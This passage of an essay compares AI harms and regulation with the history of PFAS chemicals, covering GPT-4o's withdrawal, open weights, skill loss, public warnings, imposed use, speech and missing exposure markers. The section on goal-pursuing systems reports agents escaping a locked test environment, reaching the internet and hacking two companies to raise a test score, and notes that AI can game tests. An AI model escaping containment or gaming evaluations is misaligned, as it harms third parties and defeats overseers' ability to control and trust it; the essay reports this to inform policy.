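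Naito (2025) argues in *The GPT-4o Shock* that users' attachment to a model shortens the time in which a company or regulator can still change it. The evidence is 150 posts from two days, with signs of attachment in 78 percent of the Japanese posts and 38 percent of the English ones. The posts show that withdrawing a model can be unpopular, but not that it becomes impossible, and OpenAI did eventually withdraw GPT-4o. Bringing the model back first was a commercial decision. By OpenAI's own account, GPT-5 had reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o, yet the company went on selling GPT-4o for another six months. A regulator with the power to order a recall might have kept it off the market.

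Hansen could test Swedish blood from 1957. If researchers suspect in 2030 that GPT-4o did lasting damage, though, they will be able to test the model people were talking to in 2025 only if OpenAI has kept a copy and lets them use it. After OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, programmers could still reach some editions through its developer interface, and Quiroz-Gutierrez describes users who were building their own versions that way. But four days later, Wu reports, OpenAI also removed the developers' edition that tracked ChatGPT's version, and the latest fixed edition still on offer dated from November 2024.

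Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download and copy them, and nobody can recall every copy. The copies don't decay, so they persist as PFAS do. However, a stored model does nothing until somebody runs it, while PFOS in a river reaches people without their knowledge. The argument for testing before release is stronger for these models than for hosted ones, because the developer can't withdraw them if a problem appears later.

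Switching off a model also doesn't restore skills that people stopped using while they had it. The experienced Norwegian doctors lost little skill, if any, but an organisation can lose a skill through turnover even if no individual forgets it. If a tenth of the staff who can work without the software leave each year, and nobody trains their replacements, only 35 percent of them are left after ten years. The skill's half-life is then 6.6 years, longer than that of PFOS in 3M's retired workers. Rebuilding the skill is expensive, but possible as long as somebody remains who can teach it.

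The GPT-4o case thus counts against the Center for Humane Technology's claim that there is only one chance to act. It supports Collingridge's more modest advice to keep decisions reversible.

### Open warnings and private data

For more than twenty years, 3M did not disclose what it knew about PFOS in the public's blood. People who build AI are far more open about its dangers. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. More than 1,200 had signed it by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). By 2 August it had 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive (Willison, 2026).

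In an open letter reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, employees of frontier AI labs warned that society "may need the option to buy time" but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask for a slowdown at that point.

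The public is also worried about AI, whereas in 1980 hardly anyone knew PFAS existed. In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, 64 percent of American adults said that AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll in September found that 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

But openness about catastrophic risks doesn't necessarily extend to harms from everyday use. The tools the employees asked for would not reveal whether chatbots make people lonelier or whether hiring software ranks some applicants too low. Companies also have less incentive to disclose these harms, because a finding that a chatbot harms its regular users would hurt sales. A warning that AI may soon become too powerful does little to put people off today's chatbot, and may even make it sound impressive.

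AI companies have published some findings about the effects of ordinary use, including OpenAI's on flattery and emotional reliance, but they choose which ones to publish. When a company doesn't report an effect, outsiders can't infer much about whether it is hiding a harm, so a duty to report these effects would still be worth having.

Bogen also uses a formula from Peter Sandman, an expert on communicating risk, in which risk = hazard + outrage. Hazard is the harm that experts calculate, and outrage is how strongly the public reacts. PFAS were a hazard without outrage for about fifty years. AI already provokes plenty of outrage, so governments are unlikely to ignore it for that long. But they could still focus on the wrong harms, because outrage can draw attention and money away from harms with better evidence.

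### Chosen and imposed use

Residents near DuPont's plant did not choose to drink PFOA and got nothing from it, whereas most people who talk to a chatbot choose to and get help or company in return. Limiting PFOA in water costs residents money, but limiting a chatbot takes away something its users want, as the GPT-4o protests showed. For adults' own use, that is a good reason to try informing users and improving default settings before imposing bans.

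But choice protects people only if they know what they are choosing. Zittrain told The Harvard Crimson that social media took people where they wanted to be in the moment, but that they felt less happy and more lonely overall. People can't weigh a slow harm against the benefits if they can't notice it. Users also may not control which model they are talking to. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had picked.

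Much exposure to AI is involuntary. Job applicants can't opt out of an employer's ranking software, and pupils have little say over their school's AI tutor. Baxter mentions in Just Security that search engines are adding AI features that users cannot remove. In hiring, the employer saves money while the applicant loses the interview, much as DuPont profited from Teflon while its neighbours drank water contaminated by the waste. Mandatory safeguards like those for drinking water make more sense for uses imposed on people than for a chatbot that an adult chooses to use.

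### Speech

Bogen concedes that limits on AI can affect free expression in a way that limits on industrial chemicals do not. PFOA affects the liver whatever a person believes, but a chatbot's words affect people through their meaning, and the same sentence may comfort one reader and harm another. A government that decides which sentences are harmful gains some power over opinion, which is a problem even if courts allow it. Regulators never had to consider that problem when they set limits on PFAS, so we can't learn from PFAS regulation how to weigh it. Zittrain says that thinking about the internet has moved from a framework of rights towards one of public health, and that the two are hard to reconcile because people don't even use the same words.

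This difference weakens the case for copying PFAS restrictions more than the case for copying PFAS research. Measuring whether one version of a chatbot makes people lonelier doesn't restrict anyone's speech. The objection is also weaker against rules for software that ranks applicants or reads medical scans, because such software mainly exists to help someone make a decision.

### No marker in the blood

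Exposure to AI leaves no trace in the body comparable to PFOS in a blood sample. A doctor examining a patient in 2035 won't be able to tell how much they confided in a chatbot in 2026, or whether an AI system gave their application a low ranking. Without an agreed measure of dose, regulators also can't set a numerical limit like 4 parts per trillion.

The comparison makes AI look easier to study than it is, because PFAS leave a chemical trace and AI does not. Outside scientists might never have started looking for harm from PFOA without that trace, and even with it they took more than forty years after Taves's first report to establish that PFOA harmed people.

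Usage logs could partly replace the blood marker, and they have the advantage of recording the date of every conversation. However, a log exists only as long as the company keeps it, and there are good privacy reasons to delete it. A company could delete the text but keep the dates and amounts of use. The lesson of the stored blood samples therefore still applies, but someone has to decide in advance what to store.

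### Systems that pursue goals

Unlike PFOA, AI agents can look for ways around the barriers that people put in front of them. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the incident had forced the company to pause its training.

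The history of PFAS offers almost no guidance on such an event, because the harm was sudden and its victims were identifiable companies. A yearly survey of users would have missed it, and a cap on the number of users would not have prevented it, since the agents were still in testing. Secure test environments and the power to stop a system within hours matter much more for this kind of harm.

Testing is also less dependable for AI than for chemicals. A rat study can mislead, but the chemical can't act to change the result. An AI system that pursues a high score may get one without having the quality the test is meant to measure. A government that based its AI policy only on PFAS would neglect these dangers, much as SB 53 neglects slow harms.

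### Do asbestos, plastics or social media fit better?

The table shows how well each of four comparisons matches AI on the points above and on how much people build it into other things.

| Feature of AI | PFAS | Asbestos | Plastics | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes every few months | Partly, through substitutes | No | Partly, through new materials | Yes |
| A company can switch it off | No | No | No | Yes |
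| Built into many other things | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Many people choose to use it | Partly | Rarely | Yes, though it is hard to avoid | Yes |
| Output is partly speech | No | No | No | Yes |
| Leaves no physical marker in the body | No | No | No | Yes |
| Can pursue goals | No | No | No | Partly: its software selects posts to hold attention |

Asbestos is the best match for software that an organisation has installed throughout its operations. It is hard to remove mainly because of the building around it, and a hospital that has arranged its work around an AI system could face a similar problem. But asbestos is a poor guide to harms that are hard to trace. It causes mesothelioma, a cancer so rare otherwise that doctors can usually attribute it to asbestos, and no illness can be attributed to AI in that way.

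Plastics match AI's range of uses better than PFAS do. Baxter observes that companies are putting AI into toothbrushes, toys and facial recognition. A single rule for all of AI's uses would be too strict for some and too lax for others. But people could see plastic rubbish piling up for decades, so plastics are a weaker comparison than PFAS for harms that nobody notices.

Social media resembles AI most closely. Companies change it constantly, hold the data on how people use it and could switch it off, and most users chose to use it. But Bartha's standard for analogies requires a clear connection between the features of the known case and its outcome. By that standard, social media is a weak basis for predictions about AI, because researchers still disagree about how much it has harmed young people. PFAS have less in common with AI, but scientists have established several of their harms, and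 lawsuits have made many of the manufacturers' records public.

The comparison with social media is also narrow. Bogen notes that people who compare AI with social media usually argue for content rules and for holding large central companies accountable. Content rules would not help a job applicant whom a hiring tool keeps ranking slightly too low.
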